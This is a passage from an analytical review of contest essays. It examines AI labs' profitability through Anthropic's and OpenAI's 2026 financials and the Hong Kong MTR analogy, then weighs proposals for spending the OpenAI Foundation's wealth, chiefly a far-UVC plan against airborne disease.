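While progress is fast, a copy of a leading model is always some months behind, and customers will pay to avoid the wait. Once progress stops, the copy catches up and stays level. A lab therefore can't simply stop training and collect profits, because the lead that justifies its high prices tends to end when its spending on training does.

How far prices fall depends on how easily customers can switch providers. A customer that leaves a cloud company has to move its data and rewrite software, but switching language models may take little more than sending requests to a different company. Amodei told Patel that he expected a market with a few large companies, as in cloud computing, because it is so expensive to enter. He also thought that models differ more than clouds do.

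PitchBook's investor note *Anthropic* (2026) goes further and argues that switching costs will outlast any technical lead. It puts the half-life of a benchmark lead at six to 12 months. Open models can narrow that gap, but they lack the connections to a company's own systems that keep large customers from leaving. The argument is plausible for a bank that has built its procedures around one lab's tools, but much less so for a programmer who can change models from a menu.

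### Hong Kong's subway

Michael Li's third-place essay starts by comparing the finances of AI labs to those of the company that runs Hong Kong's Mass Transit Railway (MTR). The company has to spend billions on a new line before it carries any passengers. A government formula keeps fares affordable, since fares high enough to recover the cost of construction would defeat the purpose of the railway. Each line may cover its operating costs, but it never earns enough to pay for the next one.

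Li argues that competition limits what AI labs can charge, much as the fare formula limits what MTR can charge. By his account, distillation and open-source models cut the price of API access, which lets other software use a model, about tenfold a year. A lab that charges more than the cost of serving one more request loses business to rivals. Labs can make money running each model, but not enough to fund the next training run.

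Li supports the comparison with MTR's figures. In 2018, which he calls its best year before covid, MTR earned HK$2.0 billion from transport before interest and tax. It planned to spend HK$87.9 billion on capital projects from 2024 to 2026, nearly all of them for rail. Li writes that three years of peak earnings would cover 8% of this, but the correct figure is just under 7%, or HK$6.0 billion.

That slip hardly matters, but Li's percentage also understates how much of the network fares support. Earnings before interest and tax are what remains after depreciation, a yearly charge for wear on trains and tunnels that the company paid for long ago. The charge uses no cash, so fares leave more than HK$2.0 billion a year for construction. The capital spending presumably includes renewing old lines as well as building new ones. Li's main point still holds, since even several times HK$6.0 billion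 would leave most of the bill unpaid.

Most cities and countries fill such a gap with public money. Li's examples are the London Underground, which receives grants, and China's high-speed railways, which he says are a trillion dollars in debt and lose money on 94% of their routes. He thinks AI is heading the same way, through chip subsidies, military contracts and investment by state-owned funds.

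MTR fills the gap with income from property. The Hong Kong government grants it the right to develop land at and above its stations, at a price that excludes the value the railway will add. MTR then builds apartment towers, offices and shopping malls, usually with private developers. When the trains start running, the land becomes more valuable, and MTR keeps part of the increase. Li reports that MTR owns 13 malls, manages 47 developments and makes most of its profit from property. It pays dividends and receives no operating subsidy.

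So he advises the labs to stop expecting the API to pay for training and to own something that gains value because the models exist. He ranks four candidates, starting with the one he thinks rivals would find hardest to take away:

1. Deployment rights. A government gives one lab the exclusive right to use its models on national health records, the tax system or defense logistics. The lab builds up knowledge and regulatory approvals that would take a competitor years to match.
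2. Reward data. Billions of interactions with users tell the lab which outputs worked, and it uses them to train the next generation with RL. Li calls this a land bank, because it brings in no revenue directly but gains value as it accumulates.
3. Forward-deployed integration. The lab puts its own staff inside customers' organizations, as the software company Palantir does, and sells a finished service. It might do a law firm's research for a fee based on the result, where today it would charge for tokens.
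4. Data trusteeship. A government makes one lab the keeper of a national dataset, such as patient records, with sole permission to train on it and build products from it. Li adds that this would need independent monitoring, a share of the benefits for the public, and real penalties for misuse.

Patel chose the essay for the analogy behind the list, though he could not say which assets would be an AI lab's equivalent of MTR's property.

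### What a lab would have to own

Several readers of Patel's blog thought Li had not found such assets either. Two of them pointed out that the first and fourth candidates are the same idea, since in both a government protects one lab from competition. One asked what business a lab could build on tax records that would earn back its investment, and why voters who dislike AI would let a single company have everyone's medical history. Li's safeguards would make such a deal less objectionable but also less profitable.

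MTR's deal has a political basis that the labs lack. The Hong Kong government owns about three-quarters of the company, so most of its dividends go to the public that gave up the land. Li is correct that MTR needs no operating grant, but the right to build on that land is a kind of subsidy, since the government could have sold that right to someone else for more.

Another reader disputed the second candidate, reward data, arguing that others can reproduce it and that it loses value over time. The mathematics of RL supports this objection, because results on tasks that were hard for one generation of models teach the next one little once it can do those tasks easily. A rival can also get much of the data's benefit without having it, by distilling the model the lab trained on it. Li says that weights lose value through distillation while reward data does not, but a lab profits from the data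 mainly through those weights.

The third candidate fits best with what companies already do. One reader called it the version of Li's idea that is already visible, and argued that owning the whole service is better than charging by the token. Another objected that Li had conflated two businesses, placing engineers with a customer and selling results. The same reader doubted that services would escape competition, because rival firms can offer the same legal research using another lab's model.

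A reader objected to the London comparison, writing that London's transport authority gets small subsidies compared with similar systems, and that the Underground generates cash, which the authority spends on buses and other services. If so, London is a poor example of a subway that cannot support itself, which weakens Li's claim that MTR is nearly unique but barely affects his argument about labs.

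The bigger difficulty is exclusivity. A mall above an MTR station gains from that station, and no other railway can build one in the same place. A drug company, however, gains from good language models whoever makes them. A lab that bought the drug company would share in that gain, but so would anyone else who bought a drug company, and the seller would ask a price that reflects it. The lab does better than an ordinary investor only if it gives its own subsidiary a model that competitors can't get, which means giving up sales to the rest of the industry, or if it buys before other people recognize the value. Li's government-backed candidates solve this problem, because a law can create exclusivity where the technology doesn't, but they are also the ones a government is least likely to grant.

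### Scarce computing

12 Grams of Carbon, which answered all four questions after the deadline, gave a simpler explanation. Customers want more tokens than the world's chips can produce, so anyone who can supply tokens can charge a good price. In this view, Patel's second problem is less serious than it looks, because a company serving a free copy of a leading model still needs chips to run it.

The argument depends on demand growing faster than supply. The blogger sees demand growing over days or weeks, as heavy users of coding agents spend thousands of dollars a month and large parts of the economy have barely started using AI. New data centers take months or years to build, and the power and materials for them can take decades. During that time, a seller of cheap open models cannot expand enough to lower prices. The lab with the best model can't serve everyone either, so it limits usage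 or lets the service get worse, and some customers pay for the second-best model instead.

The post also predicts that sellers will avoid a price war. They can match one another's posted prices without a secret agreement, as landlords can in a tight housing market.

An obvious objection is that the profits of a shortage should go to whoever owns the scarce resource, in this case the chipmaker Nvidia and data-center owners. The post's first reply comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis: Nvidia and its manufacturer TSMC charge less than they could, partly to avoid the attention of regulators and partly so that many of their customers survive the next recession. The blogger adds that high prices would encourage the labs to develop rival chips. These reasons for restraint apply less well to a data-center owner renting out a few thousand spare chips for a few months, who has no such market position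 to protect.

The scarcity answer explains how labs can make money while demand outruns construction, but it applies much less to the plateau that worried Patel. If models stopped improving, builders would still finish the data centers already under construction, and the supply of tokens might catch up with demand. The blogger recognized this and concluded that the labs will be fine as long as demand stays on its current path. The post also offers two less serious answers. One is to sell to governments, which have large budgets and a long record of careless purchasing. The other, which the columnist Matt Levine has made fun of, is to build a superintelligence and ask it how to make money.

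### Anthropic's accounts

When the contest closed in May 2026, entrants had to argue from leaks and guesses. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which an American company must file before selling shares to the public, later provided much better evidence. Anthropic filed it on October 26 and added third-quarter results a week later.

Anthropic's revenue grew roughly as fast as that of Amodei's imaginary lab. It rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI*. Computing costs grew much more slowly. Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing per dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026.

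These figures allow a rough test of r against g. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent that amount in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier. Revenue rose from $1.163 billion to $16.286 billion between the same two periods. The expense combines training and serving, but the split doesn't affect the sign of the result, because both are subtracted from revenue. Revenue minus computing expense rose from −$1.2 billion to $7.3 billion, so r had overtaken g when only computing is counted.

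If half the computing in each period went to training, as in the example Amodei gave Patel, and models earn their money a year after training, then Anthropic's training costs grew 3.8-fold and its models earned about 10 times what they cost to train, after subtracting the cost of serving them. A different split would change that multiple, which is due as much to the rush of new customers as to any one model.

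But Anthropic's expenses other than computing, such as staff, came to about $8.0 billion in the half-year and turned the surplus into an operating loss of $693 million. Tully (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that the company had an adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion, which excludes pay in shares and some other non-cash charges, and that its operations brought in $3.93 billion in cash.

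Headlines reported a much larger loss of $80.7 billion, but most of it was an accounting effect. Anthropic had raised money with convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. As the company's valuation rose, the notes became more valuable, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company.

The third quarter was worse. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives the exact results from the amended filing. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that more than half of the $34.5 billion in expenses for the first nine months went on computing and infrastructure, which puts the third-quarter share above $8.3 billion. The first-quarter figures below were calculated by subtraction.

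| 2026, billions of dollars | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Computing and infrastructure | 3.4 | 5.6 | over 8.3 |
| Operating profit or loss | −1.7 | 1.0 | −0.6 |

Computing costs thus grew at least as fast as revenue between the second and third quarters, and the long improvement in their ratio stopped. The second quarter was the only profitable one of the last seven. The third-quarter loss reflected a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations to charity, which is unrelated to AI economics. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The company's adjusted margin fell from 19% to 15%.

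Anthropic also blamed $5.0 billion of computing that it had rented at short notice, which cost "significantly more" than computing under its long contracts. This supports half of the scarcity argument. Customers wanted more than the company had planned for, and it could sell them the extra, but whoever rented out the extra chips took some of the gain. In Amodei's account, a lab makes money when it underestimates demand, because it has ordered less computing than it could sell. That holds if the lab turns the extra customers away, but much less well if it rents chips for them during a shortage.

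Anthropic's prices fell less than Li's essay suggests. Li's tenfold fall every year is about 44% a quarter. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts on new versions and negotiated discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, or 5% of second-quarter revenue. Li's figure presumably describes the price of a fixed level of ability, whereas Anthropic's customers moved to newer models and used them much more.

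Most of Anthropic's revenue also comes from tokens that customers use, with a smaller part from subscriptions. In Li's terms, this is fare income. His essay ends by claiming that the API "will never be profitable enough", but in the first half of 2026 Anthropic's fare income was nearly twice its total computing costs, including the training of new models. Li may still be right about a lab that has stopped growing, but the scarcity answer better fits the period in which he was writing.

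### OpenAI's losses

OpenAI sells into the same shortage but loses more than a dollar for every dollar of revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, it had revenue of about $10 billion, nearly triple the figure of a year earlier, and an adjusted operating loss of about $10.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026). The adjusted loss was $10.1 billion in the second quarter. These losses exclude share-based pay, which came to another $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), which cites a Wall Street Journal report.

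OpenAI's loss shrank relative to revenue, from 150% in the second quarter to 109% in the third. Those percentages imply second-quarter revenue of about $6.7 billion, so revenue grew by nearly 50% in three months, while costs rose by about 24%, from $16.8 billion to $20.9 billion. If both kept growing at those rates, OpenAI would break even in about a year, with revenue of roughly $50 billion a quarter, five times as much as now. Few companies of any size have grown that fast, and Anthropic's growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third.

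Scarcity cannot be a complete answer, because a shortage raises the price only of tokens that people pay for, and most of ChatGPT's users pay nothing. Anthropic built its business on coding tools for companies, while OpenAI only recently began earning more than half of its revenue from businesses.

OpenAI has tried something closer to MTR's malls, though it is not among Li's candidates. In February 2026 it began showing advertisements in ChatGPT to earn money from the large audience that its free service attracts. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that by August advertising was on course to bring in $1 billion a year. That is about 2.5% of OpenAI's annual revenue at its third-quarter level, and would cover about eight days of losses at the third-quarter rate. Advertising may grow a great deal, as it did for other internet companies with free products.

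### Bills that come due if growth stops

None of these results shows what would happen on a plateau, because nobody has reached one. The filing does contain some evidence on how loyal Anthropic's customers are. The company's net revenue retention was about 900%, which means existing customers were spending about nine times as much as they had a year before. More than 11,900 customers had spent over $100,000 in the previous 12 months, up from 950 a year earlier.

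Rapid growth of this kind shows that customers like the product, but not that they would find it hard to leave. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links the slower third quarter to a period when people disliked several of Anthropic's models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. If he is right, at least some customers respond quickly to a better model elsewhere, and switching costs are as low as Patel feared. Anthropic's seasonal slowdown may also have contributed, so a single quarter can't settle the question.

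Anthropic's computing commitments are much firmer than those of its customers, who can leave at any time (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). By the end of September, Anthropic had committed to spending about $895.4 billion, nearly all on computing and infrastructure, with payments running to 2045. About half, $447.5 billion, is due before the end of 2030. Tully examined seven of the contracts, worth $630 billion, and found that Anthropic could not cancel 70% of them by value, whether or not it used the capacity.

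In the simple model, a lab that reaches a plateau sets g to zero and lives off the revenue from its last model. Under these contracts, Anthropic would still have to pay for most of its computers if it stopped training. It owes $69.8 billion by the end of September 2027, while its third-quarter revenue, repeated for four quarters, comes to $67.8 billion. Without further growth, the payments would take all of its revenue and leave nothing for salaries. It could use the idle training computers to serve more customers, but it would have to find those customers while copies of its models were pushing prices down.

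Anthropic has time to adjust. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit before it sold any shares to the public, and its long contracts should let it replace the expensive computing it rented in the third quarter. PitchBook's Harrison Rolfes, quoted by MarketWatch, valued Anthropic at $1.42 trillion and would lower that to $1.27 trillion if its spending on AI resources passed $600 billion before 2031 and revenue failed to keep up. Its commitments so far are below $600 billion, though Mowshowitz expects it to need more computing than it has ordered.

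Anthropic does not plan to stop training new models. In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI take over the work of improving AI, and the company warns investors that it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. The plan depends on staying ahead of the copies, with each new model earning enough to pay for the next.

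## Question three: how the OpenAI Foundation should spend its wealth

OpenAI loses money, but its shares have made the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation very rich on paper. Patel's third question was how the Foundation should spend that wealth.

### Where the money comes from

Patel's figure of $180 billion for the stake was about 21% of OpenAI's value. A tax filing later gave more exact figures for the end of 2025. The OpenAI Foundation then held about $140.2 billion of equity in the company and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes a New York Times report. The total made it the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation. It had started 2025 with about $14 million on hand.

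In October 2025 OpenAI put the stake at about 26%, not counting the extra rights. It probably fell to 21% because OpenAI sold new shares, which reduces the percentage existing owners hold.

The Foundation can spend very little of this directly. It has to sell shares first, and OpenAI was not publicly traded when Patel posed the question. The Foundation would have to find private buyers, and OpenAI needs money from the same investors to cover its losses. OpenAI's $852 billion valuation is based on the price of a small part of the company, and selling a fifth of the company quickly would probably bring in less per share. Because nearly all the Foundation's wealth is in OpenAI, it might have to abandon a ten-year plan if a rival overtook the company.

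Patel gave no total or timetable for the Anthropic cofounders' pledge of 80% of their wealth. Most of that wealth is presumably in Anthropic shares, so someone would have to sell those too before a charity could spend the money. *Thoughts on the OpenAI Foundation*, an edited contest entry, predicts that billions more will come from Anthropic's employees after 2027 through donor-advised funds, accounts where donors set money aside for charity and decide later where to send it.

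Patel had good reason to ask for a strategy and not just a cause. If the Foundation chose AI safety research, for example, it would soon run out of people able to do the work, and doubling the grants would not double their number. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety, donates hundreds of millions of dollars a year. To spend $180 billion within a decade, the Foundation would have to give away tens of times as much each year.

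### Pannu's test and the case for clean air

Jassi Pannu, who won first prize, would run the Foundation as a "state-scale operation to end airborne transmission" of disease. She begins with what she calls the dual-payoff principle, which is to prefer projects that greatly improve ordinary life and also reduce the risk of a catastrophe. Most proposals for making AI go well are insurance, so they help only if something terrible would otherwise have happened.

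Pannu's test is useful, but it can lead a foundation to choose the wrong project. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion and has a 1% chance of happening, for an expected loss of $1 trillion. A project that produces $10 billion of everyday benefits and cuts the risk by a tenth is worth $110 billion. One that has no everyday benefits but halves the risk is worth $500 billion. The better argument for the test is that a foundation can measure everyday benefits as it goes along, and voters are more likely to keep paying for something they notice.

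Pannu argues that biology passes the test because AI's biggest benefits and deadliest risks both involve it. AI systems that design experiments, run them in automated laboratories and learn from the results could find cures that people would not. But viruses and bacteria are much simpler than human bodies, so AI will probably help people modify germs before it helps them cure most diseases. An attacker needs to start only one outbreak, while defenders have to get equipment to millions of places, so she wants defenses installed in buildings in advance.

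She compares this with the building she was writing in, which had clean water, sewage pipes, a refrigerator and a stove. These protect people from cholera and typhoid without anyone identifying the germ first. She thinks buildings could protect people from airborne germs in the same way, and that ending airborne transmission would add more than $1 trillion a year to the world economy. Part of the gain would come from less flu and fewer lost workdays, and part from fewer cases of chronic illnesses that researchers increasingly link to infections, such as dementia and heart disease.

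Pannu argues that the world mainly lacks political will, and she uses smallpox as her example. Edward Jenner demonstrated vaccination in 1796, but the campaign that eradicated the disease began only in 1967 and took ten years. The comparison shows how long the world can neglect a working tool, but it makes her plan look more promising than it is, because smallpox had no animal hosts and its vaccine gave lasting protection, while flu viruses constantly change and circulate in birds and pigs. The campaign also relied on fairly recent improvements, including freeze-dried vaccine that survived tropical heat. Clean water is a closer parallel, since it too depended on infrastructure that works against many germs at once.

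### Four steps and what they cost

Her main tool is far-UVC, short-wavelength ultraviolet light that kills airborne germs and appears safe for people in the room. The plan has four overlapping steps.

| Step | Budget | Years | What the money buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | $5 billion | 1–3 | Safety studies, computer models and large trials, ending with a full specification for the lamps |
| Purchase commitments | $15 billion | 1–5 | Promises to buy 100,000 lamps, then 1 million, then 10 million, under rising standards |
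| Deployment | $15–25 billion | 2–7 | Lamps in hospitals, care homes and schools in the world's 50 largest metropolitan areas, plus major airports and crowded workplaces |
| Politics and handover | $3–5 billion | 1–10 | A public campaign and thousands of trained people who move into governments |

The research should show by the end of the third year that the lamps cut transmission by more than 30%. Once pilot projects in three countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich nations, achieve a cut of at least 40%, governments would take over most of the buying. By the tenth year, Pannu expects every primary school and major transport hub in the OECD to have such equipment. She also expects deaths from seasonal flu to be 60% lower and a respiratory germ to be a tenth as likely to cause a pandemic.

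Pannu's four budgets add up to $38–50 billion, but she gives a total of $40–60 billion. The gap is small for a ten-year plan, and she may have left room for overruns, though she does not say so. A bigger limitation is that even her total uses only 22–33% of the Foundation's stake. She would spend the rest on other projects that pass her test, but she names none.

Spending $50 billion would use 5% of the gain she expects in one year, so the plan could be a good investment even if she has greatly overestimated the lamps' benefits. But the full gain requires lamps in most of the world's buildings, and she expects governments to buy those at an "orders-of-magnitude" larger scale. Ten times her budget would be $400–600 billion, most of it public money.

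If the three orders are separate, the purchase commitments cover 11.1 million lamps at about $1,350 each. Pannu expects the commitments to attract $30–50 billion of private investment and create enough manufacturing capacity to equip about 10% of the world's buildings. The world has roughly 250 billion square meters of floor space, so equipping a tenth of it would take a billion lamps if each covers 25 square meters. At that price, they would cost $1.35 trillion. Her target is plausible only if lamps become far cheaper or production is spread over many years.

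The schedule is also awkward because hospitals start getting lamps in the second year, but the main trials do not finish until the end of the third. Early installation could provide evidence if the Foundation chose at random which hospitals went first and compared them with those still waiting. Pannu wants randomized trials in the research step, but for the deployment step she says only that all hospitals in the chosen cities would get lamps. That would eventually leave no hospitals there without lamps for comparison.

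Pannu would hire Jacob Swett, who runs Blueprint Biosecurity, to lead the research program. She sits on Blueprint's board. Swett's experience makes him an obvious candidate, but a foundation about to spend $5 billion would want someone without ties to Blueprint to review the choice.

### What ultraviolet light does to infections

UV-C light damages a germ's genetic material so that it can't multiply. Ordinary germicidal lamps use 254-nanometer light, which inflames the skin and eyes, so installers usually aim them at the air near the ceiling or put them inside air ducts. Far-UVC lamps use shorter wavelengths, usually around 222 nanometers. Proteins absorb this light so strongly that the dead outer layer of the skin and the film of tears over the eye stop most of it. Germs are too small to be shielded this way. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, cites research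 in which far-UVC disinfected as well as 254-nanometer light with minimal harm to health.

A second safety question is whether far-UVC makes indoor air harmful to breathe. According to Longview, a group that advises donors, far-UVC makes small amounts of ozone and other reactive molecules from oxygen and water. These react with chemicals such as limonene, which gives cleaning products their lemon smell, and form fine particles that can harm the lungs. Blueprint Biosecurity is studying whether the particles build up to a dangerous level. Fresh air would dilute them, so the problem could be worst in poorly ventilated rooms, where the lamps would also help most.

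In a 2022 experiment, researchers continuously released bacteria into a room-sized chamber, and five far-UVC lamps reduced the number in the air by about 98%. But installing the lamps in a real building may reduce infections among the people who use it by much less, because they also catch diseases at home, on buses and from close contact.

Trials of older ultraviolet lamps have had mixed results. During a measles epidemic near Philadelphia in 1941, children in classrooms with the lamps caught the disease about a quarter as often as those in ordinary classrooms. Later school trials in New York State and England found much weaker effects, probably because the children were also infected outside class. A randomized trial in four South Australian care homes, published in JAMA Internal Medicine in 2025, put germicidal lamps in shared areas. Respiratory infections were about 9% lower, which could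 easily have been chance, and a secondary analysis put the reduction at about 12%. Both figures are well below 30%, but Pannu's lamps might do better because they use far-UVC, which can treat the air people are breathing instead of the air above their heads.

Funders were still paying for basic evidence on far-UVC shortly before the contest. Open Philanthropy recommended $3.2 million over three years for David Brenner's group at Columbia University, partly to measure transmission directly rather than only how many germs the light kills. In October 2025 Blueprint announced awards for testing far-UVC lamps on germs that people breathe out. UNMC's *Josh Santarpia, PhD, announced as EXHALE award recipient* (2025) puts the funding at about $1 million. Exhaled droplets contain mucus and proteins that might shield a virus, so they are a harder test than the sprays most laboratories use.

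Pannu does not make clear whether her 30% and 40% refer to transmission inside the treated buildings or in the whole population. If lamps reduce transmission by a fraction e in buildings that account for a fraction s of all transmission, the overall reduction is s × e. For example, a 40% reduction in buildings where half of all transmission happens would reduce overall transmission by 20%. Her deployment step does not include homes, so s could be well below 1 even after the whole budget is spent.

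The overall figure matters because an outbreak shrinks once R, the average number of people whom one infected person infects, falls below 1. This requires a reduction in transmission of 1 − 1/R, where R is the value before the reduction. The table uses typical values of R and assumes that the reductions apply to the whole population.

| Disease | R | Reduction needed | R after a 30% cut | R after a 40% cut |
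|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal flu | 1.3 | 23% | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| A flu like that of 1918 | 2 | 50% | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Covid in early 2020 | 3 | 67% | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Measles without vaccination | 15 | 93% | 10.5 | 9 |

A reduction of 30% could stop an average flu season, which makes her target for flu deaths more reasonable than it first looks. The effect would weaken over time, since people who avoid flu this year have less immunity the next. But meeting either target would not stop a new virus that spreads like Covid. Pannu opens her essay by promising to take catastrophic pandemics "entirely off the table", but later promises only a tenfold reduction in their probability. Even that reduction would need much stronger lamps, much wider coverage or other measures as well.

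The lamps would still be valuable if they slowed a virus without stopping it. With R at 3, one case leads to about 59,000 new infections in the tenth round of transmission. With R at 1.8, it leads to about 360. The slowdown would give governments weeks to distribute masks and start producing a vaccine.

### Promising to buy

The second step relies on advance market commitments (AMCs). An AMC is a binding promise, made before a product exists at scale, to buy it if it meets a set standard. If no product does, the buyer pays nothing. Suppose a factory costs $1 billion and could sell 10 million lamps at a profit of $200 each. If the maker sees only a 30% chance that customers will appear, it expects to earn $600 million, which is less than the factory costs, so it doesn't build. A promise to buy all 10 million lamps raises the expected earnings to $2 billion.

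Pannu draws on two precedents, the pneumococcal vaccine and carbon removal. Pneumococcus is a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Children in rich countries had a vaccine from 2000, but manufacturers had little reason to build factories for countries that could not pay much. Five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion in an AMC that the economist Michael Kremer helped design. Manufacturers received $7 a dose for roughly the first fifth of their supply, and no more than $3.50 after that. A company that promised 30 million doses a year for ten years could earn up to $1.05 billion from selling all of them at the lower price, plus $225 million from the AMC.

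GSK and Pfizer signed up in 2010. In 2020, Kremer and two other economists estimated that the program had reached more than 150 million children and saved 700,000 lives. They also found that coverage in poorer countries caught up with the rest of the world about five years faster than it did for the rotavirus vaccine, which had no AMC. That comparison is suggestive, but the vaccines differed in other ways, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the money.

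Critics such as Médecins Sans Frontières objected that the subsidy went to two rich companies for vaccines they had already largely developed. They also thought the price was too high, and the Serum Institute of India later entered the market at about $2 a dose. The first objection is serious for anyone who hopes an AMC will produce an invention, but less so for Pannu's plan, because far-UVC lamps already exist. She mainly needs manufacturers to make many more of them at a lower price, which the vaccine program seems to have achieved.

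Doctors in the vaccine program, though, already knew that the product prevented disease. A lamp can meet a standard for brightness, lifetime and ozone without preventing many infections. Pannu would therefore have the Foundation place a small first order under an interim standard and larger ones only after the trials. This is sensible if the Foundation is willing to cancel the large orders when the results are poor.

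Carbon removal is less useful as evidence because buyers are still waiting for most of the product. According to Trellis, Frontier is a fund of more than $1 billion run by Nan Ransohoff and 14 other employees of the payments company Stripe. The fund signs contracts with young companies in advance and pays them as they deliver verified removal.

An AMC also suits a foundation that owns shares, which it can sell gradually as the products arrive. But manufacturers have to believe they will be paid. A promise of $15 billion from a charity whose wealth depends on one unprofitable company might not persuade a bank to finance a factory, so the Foundation would probably have to sell some shares early and set the money aside.

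### Whether the plan needs AI or this foundation

One reader of Patel's blog liked Pannu's idea but said Stripe was already doing it. The reader also pointed out that the idea hardly uses AI, and asked what advantage the OpenAI Foundation had apart from capital.

The remark about Stripe is partly right. *Ending respiratory infections* (Ransohoff, Petty and Sok, 2026) announced Intercept, a $500 million philanthropic initiative that grew out of a meeting of about 40 experts at Stripe in August 2025. Its founders also make the comparison with clean water, and they want to end colds and flu. They plan to support both air cleaning and drugs or vaccines that work against many viruses at once. At the meeting they heard that such products had suited neither charities nor investors.

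They announced it on June 24, more than six weeks after the contest closed, so Pannu could not have taken it into account. Even if all the money went to air cleaning, it would cover about 1% of her budget. The American government also has a $150 million program for clean indoor air technology, according to SEJ's *Buildings May Soon Have ‘Immune Systems’ That Fight Airborne Disease* (2026). Together these programs could pay for a good deal of the early research but not for millions of lamps, so they would weaken the case for Pannu's $5 billion research step more than the case for her purchases.

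Pannu's plan is connected to AI because she expects AI to make engineered pandemics easier to start, and the solution doesn't have to use AI itself. The objection is stronger as a complaint about what she leaves out. Lamps do nothing about an AI system that escapes human control, a cyberattack on a power grid or mass unemployment, and a foundation created to make AI go well might be expected to spend heavily on those problems too.

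Capital may also be a bigger advantage than the reader suggests. Patel asked how to spend very large sums productively, and equipment is one of the few things a funder can spend billions on without first finding thousands of exceptional researchers. Few other charities could offer a $15 billion purchase commitment. Of the published answers, Pannu's is the most specific about what the Foundation would buy, in what order and with what result, though several of her numbers do not hold up.

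### Rival plans

The blogger who argued that scarce computing would make the labs profitable proposed a fund to protect people from sudden mass unemployment by giving them money, starting with San Francisco's roughly 600,000 working-age adults. The fund would combine $180 billion from the OpenAI Foundation with an assumed $180 billion from Anthropic's founders and other donors. A 5% return on $360 billion is $18 billion a year, or $30,000 for each adult. He would pay out perhaps $5,000 of that and reinvest the rest to expand the program to California and then the whole country.

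The arithmetic works for one city but much less well beyond it.

| Area | Working-age adults | $18 billion a year, per person |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 600,000 | $30,000 |
| California | about 24 million | $750 |
| United States | about 200 million | $90 |

Paying every working-age American $5,000 would cost $1 trillion a year. At a 5% return, that requires a fund of $20 trillion, about 56 times his starting fund. Growing the fund to that size by reinvesting 5% returns would take around 80 years, but he expects AI shares to grow much faster than that if AI replaces workers quickly. The plan's best feature is that a fund full of AI shares would gain the most in the future where people need its payments. He also hopes that visible checks would make the idea popular enough for the government to take it over and pay for it from corporate taxes.

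He admits that the checks would probably help San Franciscans very little in the first few years. Because the city is short of housing and the checks would attract newcomers, landlords could raise rents enough to take most of the money. The first stage would therefore spend $3 billion a year on a demonstration in one of the places least likely to show that the program works.

Nikhil Dominic, a philosophy PhD student at Cornell, doubts that AI wealth should be left to philanthropy. In *More Answers to the Dwarkesh AI Essay Competition*, he compares AI to oil. He assumes, as a worst case, that one company builds an AI able to replace people at almost any task that doesn't need fine motor skills, and that no new jobs appear. The country would then resemble an oil state, with huge income from one industry while other industries decline. Norway avoided this by putting its oil wealth into a publicly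 owned fund, and Dominic wants the United States to do the same with AI wealth.

Dominic's main argument is that nobody can hold the heads of AI labs to their talk of being generous later, and that a charity can't build infrastructure the way a government can. He writes that "American philanthropy could not build Chinese high-speed rail." Pannu's plan is partly consistent with this, since governments end up doing most of the buying. But Dominic doesn't say how or when the state should acquire its shares, or what the Foundation should do in the meantime, which was Patel's question. The Foundation could perhaps donate its own stake to a public fund, but he doesn't propose that.

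*Thoughts on the OpenAI Foundation* first suggests creating new organizations by choosing promising ideas, finding founders and helping them start. Many would stay small, but a few might grow enough to use $1 billion each. Sutter Hill, an investment firm that works this way, put $3.1 billion into companies in 2021. The entry acknowledges that such a program would soon run short of good founders and managers, and that spending billions a year would still leave most of the fortune unspent.

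Its second suggestion is to use the fortune as a guarantee. Hospitals and local governments may struggle to insure themselves against accidents or attacks involving AI, because insurers have little experience of such losses. The Foundation could act as a reinsurer, covering insurers' losses above a certain level. Such a guarantee can support a lot of activity while costing little in most years.

The guarantee might fail when people need it most, because an AI disaster large enough to bankrupt insurers would probably also cause a crash in AI shares. *Thoughts on the OpenAI Foundation* does not discuss this. The Foundation would have to swap much of its stake for safer assets before selling such cover. The basic income fund, by contrast, would be worth more when people needed it, because the losses it insures against come from AI companies doing extremely well.

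Another reader had ChatGPT turn some rough thoughts into a plan. The Foundation would start slowly, spending $450–850 million in the first year on trial programs, with more than half going to audits and other ways of checking results. Later it would mostly pay for outcomes, such as cheaper diagnostic tests or verified improvements in AI safety, and use 5% to 10% of each large program's budget to reward people who show how the measurements could be gamed. Such audits would improve Pannu's plan too, because lamp makers have an incentive to meet the standard rather than reduce infections. But the ChatGPT plan mainly describes how to choose projects, so it postpones most of Patel's question. Waiting is also risky if AI is moving as fast as most donors in the field believe.

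### What the Foundation had funded by late 2026

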